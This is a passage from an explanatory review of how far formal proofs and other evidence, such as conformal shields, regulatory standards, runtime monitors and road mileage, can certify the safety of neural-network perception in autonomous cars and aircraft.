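A contract can also help after deployment, when the true state is unknown. Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were the real one. If the camera system reports a distance of 20 m to the car in front, and the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 23 m, the controller brakes as if the gap were 14 m.

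They proved that this keeps the vehicle safe under two main conditions. The first is conformance again, meaning that the true state must always be among the candidates. The second is that any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for the gap to another car but doubtful for the position in a lane. Steering left saves a car at the right edge but would push a car at the left edge off the road. If both edges are among the candidates, there is no single "riskiest" state whose safe action is also safe in all the others.

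Miao and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with the detector YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings. They combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

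In each of the 12 remaining failures, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state was missing from the candidates. They had trained another neural network on about 5,000 recorded examples to propose these candidates, which included the true state only 91.2% of the time on new data. The choice of controller also made a large difference. One of the three controllers accounted for nine of the 12 failures, while another had none in the same weather and on the same roads.

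### Conformal guarantees and the closed loop

Conformal prediction, the method behind the enlarged runway boxes, can choose a set of candidate states that includes the true one with a stated probability. In the lane example, one could measure the error on 99 calibration images and take the 90th smallest, say 0.35 m. If the next image is drawn in the same way as those 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. That error is therefore at most 0.35 m with a probability of at least 90%, regardless of how the network works.

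Scarbro and colleagues combine such sets with a shield, a rule that blocks dangerous actions. In each state, the shield blocks an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within five steps would exceed a limit λ even if the vehicle acted as safely as possible afterwards. When perception returns several candidate states, an action must be acceptable in all of them. Sometimes no action meets this requirement, and the vehicle has to stop or call for help.

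In the simulated taxiing task, which used a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, the robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway when the shield used a set of possible states than when it relied on a single estimate. When the sets had to contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot also completed its run more often. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets became so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs.

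Scarbro and colleagues also proved a bound on the risk over a whole run, but only for when perception is perfect and the vehicle never gets stuck. Under those conditions, the probability of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, so it is useful only when λ is very small or the run is short. For imperfect perception, they describe the shield in the abstract as "resulting in local safety", meaning that each permitted action leaves a safe way to continue, but in the body of the paper they leave the proof to future work.

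The obstacle is that conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. Li and colleagues use a closely related assumption, "no distribution shift," as an example of one that a proof can rely on but that can fail in the deployed system.

Exchangeability is doubtful in a closed loop even when the weather and the road stay the same. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on pictures taken from random positions, but a moving vehicle takes pictures wherever its earlier actions have led it. Consecutive pictures are also nearly identical, so errors tend to come in runs. The shield itself changes the vehicle's actions, and therefore the images it must handle. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield switched on, recalibrating, and repeating, but they have not shown that this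 process converges.

Even with exchangeable images, the guarantee applies to one image at a time, as in randomized smoothing. With 99% coverage at 20 frames per second, the candidate set could miss the true state about once every five seconds. Whether a miss is harmless depends on where the vehicle is and what the controller does next.

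## What certificates cover in vehicles and aircraft

Nearly all the proofs described so far concern a single network that processes one image at a time. A driverless car combines images from several cameras, often with data from other sensors, and tracks objects from frame to frame. At its 2021 AI Day, Tesla presented a driving system that takes 1280 × 960 pixel images from eight cameras 36 times a second. Waymo's announcement *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (2024) lists 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses.

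| System | Input at one moment | Frames linked over time | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 classifier, 138 million weights | one 224 × 224 image | no | small pixel changes around single photographs, sometimes to only one pixel |
| Taxiing aircraft in simulation | one 8 × 16 grey image | only through the aircraft's motion | images that a generator can produce for one stretch of runway |
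| Tesla, 2021 | eight 1280 × 960 images | yes | no published proof |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 cameras, 6 radars, 4 lidars | yes | no published proof |

According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest input in the 2026 verification competition has about 1.2 million numbers, for a network with 1.8 million parameters. The benchmark that uses it has only six problems, with an average time limit of one hour each. Tesla's eight cameras delivered about eight times as many numbers as that input at every instant. Vision-based landing is harder to compare because, according to *LARD 2.0*, its developers typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

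### Would a certificate have covered real failures?

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. However, the NTSB named the safety driver as the probable cause because she was looking at her phone instead of the road.

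A robustness proof for single images would not have helped, because it starts from a correct label and part of this failure came from how the software linked the frames. A perception contract on her position and speed could have described the failure, but nobody knows how to prove that a real camera system satisfies such a contract.

Some crashes happen in situations the system was not designed to handle. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic, so a proof that it performed its intended task would not have covered this crash.

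Weather tests perception more directly. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into four Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust. Opening an investigation doesn't establish a cause. No existing certificate covers such conditions for a real car. The proofs for the runway detector covered only tiny changes in brightness, and the proofs with a world model apply only in simulation.

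*Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Those facts don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and chose a bad route. A perception certificate could matter only in the first case, and no existing certificate covers a rearranged road.

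Physical attacks come closest to what certificates cover. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their test classifier misclassified the sign in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The masking defence for traffic signs could guarantee the right answer against one small sticker, for images that pass its check, but that guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it used several stickers spread over the sign.

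### What regulators and standards ask for

For an aircraft, "certification" means approval by an authority, not a mathematical certificate. Engineers normally trace each part of the software to a written requirement and measure how much of the program their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is useless for a neural network because a single test runs every neuron. Authorities therefore need other evidence, but none of the main documents requires a formal proof.

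| Document | Status in late 2026 | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance, published March 2024 | permitted as evidence of robustness |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft, due 31 December 2026 | not mentioned in the committee's 2025 outline |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published December 2024 | not required |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | in force since January 2021 | not required |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to verify that a trained network is robust in adverse conditions. For computer vision, the test cases should include conditions such as snow and fog, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods "promising" but says they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using them to find inputs for adversarial training, which does not prove robustness.

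The guidance also asks for a limit on how much worse a network may do in operation than in development. A local proof can't supply this. EASA gives a classical formula:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension of the type of network, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. With d at 1 million, n at 10 million and δ at 0.1%, the limit is 0.55, so the error rate could be up to 55 percentage points higher in operation than in training. Lowering the limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples.

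EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and points to a large separate test set as an alternative. By a standard inequality, about 35,000 independent test images give 99.9% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. This holds only if the test images come from the same conditions in which the network will operate.

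Approval also depends on where and how the network runs. Developers must assess changes made after training, such as a new number format, whose rounding can invalidate a proof. To use an approved landing system at another airport, they must verify its robustness again.

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. They concluded that the methods can serve several certification objectives but need further work to handle networks with many inputs. The remaining-life networks that Collins contributed to the verification competition have only 400 to 800 inputs.

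EASA is still developing its formal rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends to operations with no human present. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving toward requirements for each domain. An EASA (2026) paper for a conference that month lists robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence the agency expects, but doesn't mention formal proofs.

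The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Aviation gives each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only level C and below, and only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and stay fixed afterwards. EASA will at first also reject machine-learning components at levels A and B. A proof would not lift either restriction, so a landing network whose failure could by itself cause a crash would be excluded.

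The first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The FAA wants evidence about properties of the network itself, including how much its output changes when its input does. Bound propagation could provide evidence of such changes for small input regions. The FAA's first test case is a small Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The network has assurance level D and uses no camera. The FAA agreed on a way to approve it using evidence about its data, training and test performance.

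Standards and regulations for road vehicles follow a similar pattern. ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to provide a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence about data, training, testing and operation. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on track tests, road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation. The UN's broader draft regulation for automated driving also centres on a safety case and monitoring vehicles in service.

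### The evidence developers use instead

Developers usually begin by restricting where and when the system may operate, for example to certain streets or clear weather. This makes testing easier, but the system must then detect when it is about to leave those conditions.

Redundancy helps when one sensor fails. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million cases. Heavy spray or an oddly shaped object could affect both sensors, and then they would miss the same obstacle much more often.

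Monitors check for signs of error during operation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation, which compares redundant measurements. The four corners of a runway of known size give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no position and orientation fits all eight coordinates, at least one corner must be wrong. However, the check can miss errors that agree with each other, as when a network finds all four corners of the wrong runway. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* therefore proposes monitoring the network's internal features as well.

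Simulation lets developers repeat rare events thousands of times, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated images are. Driving on real roads avoids that problem. In the analysis *Fortune* reported, Waymo covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This is much stronger evidence about road safety than any certificate in this field provides, because it includes real weather, real sensors and other people's mistakes.

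The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, and it applies only to the places and conditions in which Waymo drove. Waymo also changed its software and hardware over those miles, so the average may not describe the latest version. A crash rate also doesn't show how often perception failed without causing a crash. According to Waymo, the cars that entered the freeway closure caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them.

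Deaths are too rare for even this much driving to show whether a fleet's fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance, and a major software update could arguably restart the count.

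### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Some researchers think testing will never be enough for the most dangerous AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such systems with a world model that describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Its coauthors include Szegedy, who helped discover the adversarial examples that prompted work on neural network verification, and Barrett, who worked on both Reluplex and the 2026 proofs about emergency braking.

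Those braking proofs already have all three parts on a small scale, but nothing proves that their simulated images match a real camera's.

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this objection in general terms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof is about a model and that nobody can prove the model matches the world or that its input measurements are complete and correct. The proof therefore applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold there. Li and colleagues found that authors rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

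Dickson's point is correct, but it applies to all engineering calculations. Engineers can't prove that the steel in a bridge matches their equations either, so they test the steel and add a safety margin. A proof can still reduce how much has to be tested. In the lane-keeping example, testers only had to check the limits that the proof assumed for the position error and the disturbance. The analogy is weaker for cameras, because street scenes, unlike steel, don't vary in just a few measurable ways.

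A world model can also allow for uncertainty by covering a wide range of lighting, road surfaces and sensor errors. A wider range is more likely to include the conditions the car meets, but it makes the proof harder. Another option is to compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simple backup when they disagree. A car might then be able to stop safely, but an aircraft just above the runway has fewer options.

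The case for proofs is stronger for narrow components with few inputs and a clear definition of correct behaviour. Researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which take five numbers as input instead of an image. Even there, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds the proofs incomplete, because formal verification has covered only selected properties and nobody has used it to show that such a network follows the intended policy across the whole grid of possible inputs.

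In a car, the software that decides when to brake is a more realistic target for verification than the camera network. Uber's software waited one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Trying to prove that software safe, using a simple model of the car's motion, could have exposed situations in which the delay causes a collision even when perception is perfect, but it would not have made the software recognise the woman with the bicycle.
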